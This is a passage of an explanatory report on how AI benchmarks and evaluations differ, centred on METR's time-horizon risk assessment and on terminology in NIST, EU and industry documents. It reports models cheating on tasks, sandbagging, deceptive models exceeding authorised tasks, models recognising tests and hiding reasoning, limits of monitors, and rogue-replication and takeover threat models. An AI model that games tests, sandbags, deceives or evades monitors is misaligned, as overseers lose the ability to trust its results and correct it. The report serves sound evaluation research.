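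The first danger is that AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise cause capabilities to grow very rapidly. The second is *rogue replication*, in which a system obtains the resources it needs to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. METR considers an AI takeover unlikely as long as no system can do either. For GPT-5, it had also assessed whether a model could sabotage its developer's work, but it dropped that question in November because it had trouble deciding which kinds of sabotage to cover. The November assessment did not cover biological weapons or other forms of misuse, so a favourable conclusion does not apply to them.

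The benchmark consists of 170 software tasks. METR has an estimate of how long a skilled person needs for each one, mostly from timing contractors. After a model has attempted them all, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ describes how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It was 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Codex-Max's 80% horizon was only about 30 minutes. Its two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.82, which gives it a 91% chance of success on a ten-minute task and a 29% chance on an eight-hour one. Its success rate therefore declines gradually with task length, with no sharp cutoff at the 50% horizon.

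The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models similarly, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either model's estimate.

An evaluator who stopped here could report that the new model was slightly better than GPT-5 at software tasks. METR then checked the scores. A language model screened 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. People read those 27 and confirmed cheating in 14, which METR counted as failures. METR also read many failed runs from an earlier version of the model and found seven faulty tasks, some of which required tools the agent did not have. The model's measured time horizon depends on how the evaluator treats the cheating runs and the faulty tasks.

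| Treatment of the runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks kept (METR's main figure) | 2 h 42 min |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks kept | about 3 h 48 min |
| Cheating counts as success, seven faulty tasks removed | about 5 h 15 min |

METR had good reasons for its main figure. The cheating was unambiguous, and searching for faults only among failed runs can raise the score but never lower it, because nobody looks for tasks that were too easy to pass. Removing the seven tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%. Still, two choices that sound defensible can nearly double the result from the same runs.

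Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's answers to a list of questions that METR calls an assurance checklist. OpenAI stated that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model, had not directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any tools known to improve its performance drastically. METR did not verify these answers and assumed they were true. OpenAI also had a legal right to review the report and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

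METR also had little time. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft of the report two days later.

METR then made a forecast, because a company can use a powerful model internally long before releasing it. It extrapolated the growth in OpenAI's time horizons over six months, allowing for a model that might already have existed 60 days before release. The pessimistic end of the forecast (the 97.5th percentile) was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR took 20 hours as a cautious upper bound. If removing the seven faulty tasks raises the forecast in proportion, it becomes about 17 hours, still under the bound. Counting the cheating as success too would raise it to about 26 hours, which is over the bound, so the decision about cheating mattered more to the argument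 than it appears to from the table.

METR then had to connect 20 hours with the dangers. Suppose people have to check and correct an AI system's code, and this takes a share $r$ of the time they would have needed to write it themselves. Even if the AI works instantly and for nothing,

$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{1}{r}$$

so a tenfold speed-up requires checking to take no more than a tenth of the original time. METR thought that people would need longer than this, at least in some areas, because a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail half of the 20-hour tasks and at least a fifth of much shorter ones. Rogue replication would demand even more reliability, since police and fraud investigators would be working against the system.

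METR also argued that benchmarks tend to overstate what agents can do. The programmers in its trial had worked more slowly with AI tools at a time when the best models had time horizons of about an hour. Agents that could solve hour-long coding tasks had also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated the time horizon as a rough upper limit on what a model could do in real conditions. It concluded that the risk of takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months was very low, provided that progress stayed on trend.

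In Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula, the 170 tasks and the fitted curve supply $M(F)$. Everything else in the report concerns $A$: the checks for cheating, OpenAI's answers, the forecast, and the argument about reviewing code. The weakest parts are those furthest from the benchmark. METR had been making such forecasts for only eight months, and it said it could not rule out a break in the trend.

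### Where time horizons stand

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the time horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. The longest horizon was then about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling every seven months, or growing by a factor of 3.3 per year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a factor of ten per year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

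METR's upper bound of 20 hours was soon out of date. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, already close to METR's pessimistic forecast for OpenAI's models in April. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because METR (2026) had revised its tasks and software in January. But with a horizon of 27 hours, METR's argument of November 2025 is no longer grounds for reassurance about today's models. These models may still be unable to do what the threat models describe, but evaluators need other evidence to show this.

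METR now tries to measure some of the effects directly. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to analyse how much AI speeds up a developer's own progress, and whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. A first assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic followed in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. This figure can't be compared directly with the older tenfold threshold, which concerned the speed of individual researchers, because progress also depends on things such as computing power.

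The horizons themselves have become harder to measure. The interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that it was this wide because the model had solved nearly all the tasks, the benchmark contains few very long ones, and METR had often guessed how long a person would need for them. Better estimates are expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design.

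Statisticians have also questioned the human times used to calculate the horizons. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in these averages and for the people who failed. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

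Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A short doubling time could partly reflect models moving through the range where longer tasks are barely harder, but current horizons are well beyond that range.

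The main limit is that most of METR's tasks have answers a program can check, and developers train models on the same kind of problem. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is criticizing an extrapolation that others built on METR's chart, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Even so, the size of the gap supports METR's older view that a horizon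 measured on tidy tasks overestimates what a model can do on messier ones.

### Thresholds and release decisions

To judge that a risk is acceptable, evaluators need some idea of what would be unacceptable. METR's tenfold speed-up is one threshold for this. Companies set their own, often by describing a capability in words. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if, roughly, it gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, which no benchmark measures directly.

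OpenAI deals with the difficulty in two stages. *Scalable evaluations* are automated tests that approximate the capability and can be run often. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have crossed the threshold. *Deep dives* then gather further evidence on whether it has, and may include red teaming by experts, laboratory studies with people or work by outside evaluators. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

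Most scalable evaluations are benchmarks in this report's sense, and the two stages together come close to an evaluation. This resembles medical screening, in which a cheap test selects the people who need a thorough examination. As with screening, the two possible errors have different consequences. A false alarm leads the company to spend some money on a deep dive, but if the benchmark misses a dangerous model, there may be no deep dive to correct the error. The indicative scores must therefore be low enough to catch a dangerous model that happens to do badly on the benchmark.

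Test results sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. These are propensities, which a capability test could have missed. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

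The decision depended on both the test results and a standard that OpenAI had set itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. With looser requirements, the same scores might have led to a release in October.

### What an absence of failures can show

Safety evaluators often hope to find no bad behaviour, such as harmful answers or attempts to escape. Burden and colleagues note that safety tests tend to look for extreme cases, whereas benchmarks usually report averages. If evaluators find no bad cases, they have to ask how common such cases could be and still have gone unseen.

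The arithmetic for repeated attempts applies here too. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial, set the chance of a clean record over $n$ independent trials to 5% and solve for $p$ to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 trials, the limit is 0.99%. A model that fails about once in a hundred uses has a one in twenty chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a million people each used it once a day, it could fail almost 10,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure, which is rarely practical when each trial takes an agent an hour.

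Even the 1% figure assumes that the trials are independent. Evaluators who run 30 prompts ten times each have 300 trials but only 30 situations. If the model always responds the same way to a given prompt, the limit for new prompts is 9.5%.

It also assumes that somebody would notice every failure. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR used a language model to search 51 transcripts for signs of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model flagged seven, but people read them and found that all were false alarms. With no real cases among 51 independent runs, the limit would be 5.7%. But in an earlier trial on artificial examples, the same kind of monitor had caught only 79% of the sandbagging. If it missed real cases at the same rate, the limit would rise to about 7.2%. METR drew no confident conclusions from such a small sample.

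The most demanding assumption is that real use resembles the tests. Ordinary users will ask for things that the evaluators never thought of, and attackers will search for inputs that cause failures. The average failure rate hardly matters to an attacker, because if one prompt in a million reliably gets past a safeguard, whoever finds it can use it every time. Statistics can't establish that the tests resemble real use, so evaluators have to argue from the threat model that they tested the right situations, and keep looking for failures after release.

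### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also differ from real use because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such a model could underperform to avoid restrictions and so seem less capable than it is. In a test of propensities, it could behave well only because it detects signs of a test.

By late 2025, METR expected models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise its tasks easily. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without being sure of it or acting on it, and a cautious model might also raise the question in real use.

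In the worst case, a model would always behave well when it suspected a test. If it suspected one in 96% of trials, only about 12 out of 300 trials without a failure would show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions would be 22% instead of 1%. Nothing suggests that Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but a clean record alone could not rule it out.

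METR's *Notes* describe research from November 2026 on how models detect that they are being tested. Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. This is worse than only detecting that a test is under way, because a model could then show its full ability in capability tests and its best behaviour in alignment tests. The clues were often a fake-looking environment or an obvious *honeypot*, an opportunity to misbehave that the testers had planted as bait. Test designers can remove such clues.

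Evaluators can look for signs that awareness has affected a result by comparing the model's behaviour in runs where it voiced a suspicion that it was being tested with runs where it did not. However, less realistic scenarios will usually prompt more suspicion, so a difference between the two groups may come from the scenarios. Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning. METR did this for GPT-5 and its successor and found no sign of deliberate underperformance, but it called its evidence weak. It relied more on the scores agreeing with the long-term trend, other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations. A model that was hiding its ability would have had to do so consistently across all of these.

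Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful. The AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The Institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

### Ad hoc judgement and reporting standards

Critics can fairly call broad evaluations ad hoc and subjective, because people make so many decisions between the runs and the conclusion. In METR's report, people decided which 14 runs involved cheating, which seven tasks were faulty, how far back to date the model and how many hours of work would be dangerous. A different team might have chosen differently. A benchmark with a fixed answer key leaves much less room for such decisions after the results are in.

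Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval* (2026), find no generally established protocol for AI evaluations beyond the practices of the leading developers, who have a strong incentive to make their own systems look good. A company could report only the benchmarks on which its model does well, or pick the most flattering metric after seeing the results. In the reports they publish with their models, leading developers say little about why they chose particular tests or whether they ran others and left them out.

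Their remedy is *preregistration*, which medicine and psychology already use. Before testing, the evaluators record their goals, design and analysis plan. They may still change the plan, but they have to document and justify the change, so readers can see which decisions came after the results. For METR's evaluation, this could have meant stating in advance what would count as cheating or as a faulty task, and applying the rule to successful runs as well as failed ones. Evaluators can't anticipate everything, since they find many faults only by reading transcripts, and preregistering a plan doesn't show that it was a good one.

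Reporting standards are meant to let outsiders follow the reasoning after the event. STREAM, published in August 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, developers should explain how a test relates to a threat, how they elicited the model's abilities and marked its answers, and how well people do on the same test. They should also say how the results led to their conclusion, how long the staff had to interpret the evidence, and whether the staff disagreed. Finally, they should say which results would have overturned the conclusion, so that readers can tell whether it depended on the test at all.

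Benchmark scores need such standards too, even though they look objective. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the model, benchmark and metric combinations, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. A fixed test therefore removes some subjective choices but hides others, so a company that replaced its evaluations with benchmarks would still face the criticism.

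Assessors can't always disclose all their evidence. When METR assessed the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic, the company had the right to remove anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the removals and list much of what was missing. Much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers know how uncertain the assessors were, but can't check whether they would have weighed the evidence in the same way.

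## How laboratories, governments and laws use the two words

People outside a company usually see only an assessment's conclusion and the names of its methods, and organisations use those names differently. One organisation uses "evaluation" for a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, while another uses it for several months of work that ends in a decision about a release. The context often makes the meaning clear, but when it doesn't, a reader can mistake a benchmark run for a finding that a model is safe.

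### Several meanings in one report

Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations guided the writing of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its chapter on risk management introduces benchmarks and model evaluations together as "standardised tests" of how well AI systems perform specific tasks, a description that hardly distinguishes the two.

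A table in the same chapter has separate entries for benchmarks and model evaluation. A benchmark compares systems on a fixed set of tasks, while model evaluation covers the processes and tests that measure one model's performance on a particular task. The glossary also treats a benchmark as a standardised test, but it defines evaluations more broadly, as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment. By that definition, the red-teaming exercises, field tests and audits that the table lists alongside model evaluation are evaluations too.

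The table's subject is "risk analysis and evaluation", which uses "evaluation" in another sense. In risk management, evaluating a risk means comparing its estimated level with set criteria and deciding whether it is acceptable. This sense is the closest to Grey and Segerie's convention because it ends in a judgement. Bengio and colleagues also describe the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context.

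Most of these shifts are harmless, but one sentence can be read in two quite different ways. Bengio and colleagues write that companies and governments partly rely on "these evaluations" for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. The paragraph before that sentence uses "evaluations" to mean standardised tests, but the glossary defines the word as a much wider inquiry.

### NIST's hierarchy of terms

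NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for an international standard on assessing AI systems, uses "evaluation" as the most general term. To evaluate something is to determine, using a defined and documented method, whether or how far it meets a set of criteria. The term covers both a company comparing software suppliers and an inspector checking an AI system against a standard.

*Testing* is one method of evaluation. It follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure and measures particular characteristics. One of NIST's examples is scoring a system on how many inputs from a specified dataset it answers as expected, which is what a benchmark does. User interviews are another method, and NIST suggests that an organisation might start with them and then run a benchmark based on what the users need.

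*Verification* and *validation* are evaluations with particular goals. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Suppose a clinic orders a system that sorts patients' messages by urgency, and the contract requires it to sort 95% of 1,000 sample messages correctly. A benchmark made of those messages can be enough to verify the system. The same score may contribute only a little to validation, which also requires knowing who at the clinic reads the messages marked as routine, how soon they read them, and how much harm a missed emergency would do.

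NIST kept to this hierarchy in NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft with advice on "automated benchmark evaluations" of language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes these as one type of evaluation. They may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but they cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation. The double name is clumsy, but it identifies both the instrument and the broader category it belongs to.

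NIST accepted comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and the International Network still cited it as an initial public draft in its July guidance. In the consultation, NIST asked which terms the field should standardise. In August, a year after the outline, it again asked for comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, this time for its TEVV-Athlon framework.

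On 24 November 2026, NIST requested comments on a separate draft about studies of uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The title uses "SI" where NIST's earlier documents used "AI", and the centre responsible, formerly CAISI, is now CAISSI. Anyone searching for the agency's guidance on AI evaluations may need both sets of initials.

### The International Network's testing run

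The International Network has also changed its vocabulary, including its name. It was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the new name replaces "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the July guidance is the first best-practice document the group has completed.

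In that guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. Several evaluations together make a "testing run". In a footnote, the Network acknowledges that others often call the single set a "benchmark" and the whole activity an "evaluation". Grey and Segerie use the words that way, so the Network would call their benchmarks evaluations.

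A testing run is still less than an evaluation as Grey and Segerie define it, because it includes only tests of a model's capabilities. The Network's guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, red teaming, uplift studies or tests of propensity. An organisation could therefore follow all of the guidance, which has "evaluation" in its title, without reaching a conclusion about safety. The Network recommends combining automated tests with other methods, and suggests that automated tests can be particularly valuable for screening.

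The Network's document uses "evaluation" in both senses, even though it has its own glossary. The Network tells evaluators to establish first why they are doing "an evaluation", and one possible reason it gives is to assess the risk that criminals misuse a model for cyberattacks. Here the word again means the whole activity. A page later, the Network tells them to select evaluations that fit their objectives, starting with a survey of public benchmarks, so there the word means the individual tests.

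### Six approaches to evaluation

Researchers are no more consistent than governments. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and business customers both talk about "capability evaluations", but developers want to know whether a system is safe to deploy, while customers want to know whether it can take over a task in their organisation.

The survey labelled each paper by its goals, its methods and who produced it. The labels recorded, for instance, whether a paper reported averages or extreme cases, whether its tasks were fixed in advance, and whether its purpose was comparison, understanding or assurance. Papers with similar labels formed clusters, which the survey describes as six paradigms.

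| Paradigm | Share of papers | Main purpose | Typical method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 57% | Comparing systems | Fixed tasks with objective answers, summarised as an average | ImageNet |
| Exploratory | 14% | Testing a hypothesis about how a system works | A few tasks designed to isolate one behaviour | A study of whether models that learn "A is B" also learn "B is A" |
| Construct-oriented | 12% | Measuring an underlying ability | Inferring the ability from patterns in the answers, often with methods from psychology | A study of models' ability in school mathematics |
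| Evals | 10% | Gaining assurance about safety, or understanding unsafe behaviour | An interactive search for bad cases, which people judge | The 2022 red-teaming study by Ganguli and others |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | 8% | Guaranteeing predictable behaviour | Establishing limits on failure under defined conditions | Work on self-driving cars |
| Real-world impact | 3% | Measuring the effect on people who use AI | Trials with human participants | A study of how helpful people find language models for mathematics |

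The shares add up to a little more than 100% because a few papers belong to two paradigms.

Benchmarking and evals use different methods largely because they have different aims. Benchmarking compares systems, which requires fixed conditions, while evals search for the worst thing a system might do, so testers have to adapt their questions to each answer. Two systems will then face different questions, which makes their results harder to compare. Burden and colleagues found that researchers do most of the benchmarking, while companies that deploy models also run evals, often with specialists in security or biology.

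Some work fits both terms. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used language models to write a large and varied set of test questions, creating a standardised benchmark intended to provide assurance about safety. The ARC team's 2023 tests of agents count as classic examples of evals, although they consisted of twelve tasks chosen in advance. METR's time horizon would probably fall between benchmarking and the construct-oriented approach, because METR uses a fixed set of tasks to infer a more general property of the model.

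None of the six paradigms is an evaluation in Grey and Segerie's sense. An "eval" here can be a single red-teaming exercise with no conclusion about risk, and a controlled trial of uplift would belong under real-world impact. A complete safety assessment would need to combine several paradigms. Burden and colleagues recommend such combinations but found them still fairly rare, apart from the mix of benchmarks and evals that leading developers use.

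The percentages describe the sample and don't measure how common each kind of work is overall. The researchers chose recent and influential papers, deliberately looked for variety, and warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented. Their term TEVV comes from the formal verification of software and refers to work that aims at guarantees, whereas NIST uses it for assessments that can include questionnaires and ordinary people planning a trip.

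### What EU law requires

In law, the meaning of a word can determine what a company has to do. The EU AI Act of 2024 defines neither "benchmark" nor "evaluation", and Burden and colleagues show that it uses "evaluation" in two senses. In Article 51 the word refers to measuring capabilities, and in Article 55 to identifying risks.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act determines which general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, carry "systemic risk". This is roughly a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools and methods. The article names benchmarks among these tools, so a benchmark can be enough to classify a model. Often no benchmark is needed, because the Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic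 operations.

The European Commission can also place a model in the category by its own decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, the amount of training data, the number of users, and "benchmarks and evaluations" of its capabilities. The annex does not define the difference between the two, but it applies both to capabilities, so "evaluations" can hardly mean a judgement about risk here.

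The Act also lets the Commission amend the thresholds and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. Anyone who applies Article 51 therefore needs the current figures as well as the 2024 text.

Article 55 also requires developers of models in this category to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This must include adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A fixed set of known jailbreaks might count as adversarial in a weak sense, but a set of exam questions would not. A separate point in the article requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. "Model evaluation" in the Act is thus one duty among several, and what Grey and Segerie call "evaluation" corresponds to at least these two duties together.

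Developers can show that they comply by using the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists benchmarks as one possible method for model evaluation, along with red teaming, uplift studies and simulations. Appendix 3 sets standards for evaluations, which, as the Network notes, must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

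*Internal validity* means that the result reflects what the testers meant to vary or measure rather than faults in the test. The program that detected collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains would fail this requirement. *External validity* means that the result carries over to real conditions, and *reproducibility* means that others can obtain the same result. Results from a well-documented benchmark are easier to reproduce because the items and the scoring rule are fixed. External validity is harder to establish, and more items of the same kind are not enough. Developers need other evidence, such as a trial with users or data from actual use.

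### System cards and test software

Companies often use "evaluation" for a single test and another name for the whole procedure or its later stages, such as the Frontier Model Forum's "assessment" and OpenAI's "deep dives". This use of "evaluation" is narrower than Grey and Segerie's, which covers the full assessment.

Readers are most likely to open *system cards*, which companies publish with new models to describe how they trained and tested them. In its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic used "evaluations" for both multiple-choice questions about biology and a controlled trial in which people wrote plans with and without a model. The questions measure what the model can answer, while the trial measures how much it helps people to write plans, but not to carry them out. Both are useful, but because they share a label, readers have to check the description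 of each test to see what it measures.

Test software has made the short form "eval" even more common. Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, builds each test from the parts of a benchmark: a dataset of items, a "solver" that prompts the model or runs it as an agent, and a scorer. A test starts with the command "inspect eval", and a companion collection of ready-made tests, many of them well-known benchmarks such as GPQA, is called Inspect Evals. The Network likewise describes Inspect and Moonshot, a similar program, as "evaluation software" that comes with many public benchmarks installed.

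This is convenient and harmless for a programmer. The risk comes when someone copies a term from the program into a summary for managers. For example, Inspect records the status of a run as "success" when the run finishes without a technical error, even if the model answered every question wrongly or complied with every dangerous request.

The following table compares the main usages.

| Source | Date | "Benchmark" | "Evaluation" |
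|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | A tool for measuring capabilities; no definition | Measuring capabilities in Article 51, identifying risks in Article 55 |
| Grey and Segerie | 2025 | An individual measurement tool | A complete safety assessment |
| Burden and colleagues | 2025 | A standardised test for comparing systems | The whole field; "evals" are safety tests, often adversarial |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Usually falls under "scalable evaluation" | Often a single automated test |
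| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | One method of model evaluation | Any of several methods, subject to standards of validity |
| NIST, outline of a standard | 2025 | An example of testing | The general term, with testing as one method |
| NIST, AI 800-2 | January 2026 (draft) | The instrument in one type of evaluation | The general term |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | A standardised test for comparing systems | A standardised test in one passage, any systematic assessment in the glossary |
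| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | 2026 | A fixed test set, usually automated and without human participants | An umbrella term; "evals" is industry shorthand, most often for benchmarks |
| International Network | July 2026 | Others' word for a single evaluation, though the Network uses it too | One set of tasks; the whole activity is a "testing run" |
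| Inspect | In use in 2026 | A ready-made test in the collection | Running any test |

### When the difference misleads

Much of this variation is harmless. The Network explains its terms, and nobody who reads "automated benchmark evaluation" will expect a trial with volunteers. A programmer who says "I ran the evals overnight" is not claiming that a model is safe. The variation becomes a problem when the broader meaning of a word suggests a conclusion that the work doesn't support.

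NIST's AI Technology Evaluation uses secret data to test and grade models in select areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). In Grey and Segerie's terms, it is a set of benchmarks. Participation is voluntary and open to any model that meets the technical and evaluation criteria, according to PYMNTS. NIST has warned against reading too much into early results because there are few datasets and tasks so far. A company could still truthfully advertise that NIST had evaluated its model, and many customers would picture something like a safety inspection.

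A correctly named benchmark can still mislead if its purpose sounds broader than its method. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, its first benchmark through a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says it is meant to help government agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry. A score can help by showing how a model handles chemical questions, but the risk also depends on who could use the answers, whether they could obtain the materials, and which safeguards stand in the way. An official who reads the description quickly might expect the score alone to determine the risk.

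"Uplift" can cause the opposite mistake, leading readers to take an ordinary benchmark score for the result of a study of people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares how several organisations use the word. RAND, a research institute, applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute uses it mainly for the extra help AI would give people with harmful aims. OpenAI has used it for an improvement from one version of a model to the next. "We found little uplift in biology" could therefore refer to a trial with volunteers or to two nearly equal benchmark scores.

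"Baseline" has a similar problem. The same glossary notes that people use it both for a comparison group without AI and for a measurement of the same people before they had access to it. If volunteers do better in their eighth week with a model than in their first, practice may explain the improvement, and only a separate comparison group can rule that out.

Such mistakes can matter in practice. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A manager who was told "no change on our evaluations" would have had no warning of these errors. In another study, researchers looked at more than 300,000 real interactions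 in a medical setting and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

The law leaves some room for the same confusion. A developer might report that it has "performed model evaluation" and attach a long table of benchmark scores. The table could help show that the model is highly capable under Article 51, but it would not show, for the purposes of Article 55, whether anyone had attacked the model or connected the scores with a systemic risk.

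### Questions to ask of any report

The answers to five questions usually show what kind of work an author means by "benchmark" or "evaluation", even if the reader doesn't know which definition the author prefers.

- What did the testers do? They may have run a fixed list of items, searched freely for failures or observed people at work. "We conducted extensive evaluations" fits all of these.
- What exactly did they test? It could be a model with or without safeguards, or the finished product.
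- Which harm or use did they have in mind, and how does the test relate to it? The Network asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the property of interest directly, is only related to it, or predicts a real outcome. For the last two, there should be evidence of the link.
- Who turned the results into a conclusion, and what else did they consider? If nobody did, the report contains measurements, however many there are.
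- Which result would have led to a different decision? Developers who follow the STREAM reporting standard should state this.

Suppose a company announces that its new model "passed its chemistry evaluations". According to the system card, the company gave the model 300 multiple-choice questions with its safeguards on, and "passed" means that it scored below 60%. A low score could mean that the model was unable to answer the questions correctly or that it refused to answer them, so readers can't judge its knowledge of chemistry unless the company also publishes the number of refusals.

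The other three questions concern the 60%. If the company chose that figure because specialists found that people who score lower cannot carry out a particular step towards a weapon, it has the start of an argument about risk, which others can examine and dispute. If it chose 60% because the previous model scored 58%, it has compared two models, and the conclusion about safety depends on what it knew about the older one.

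## When a single benchmark can serve as an evaluation

With most benchmarks, readers have to work out what the score means for a decision. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, turns its score into a grade from Poor to Excellent. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (*AILuminate*, 2025) want the grade to help people without technical training answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" AILuminate is therefore a good case for testing whether a single benchmark can serve as an evaluation.

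### AILuminate's prompts and grades

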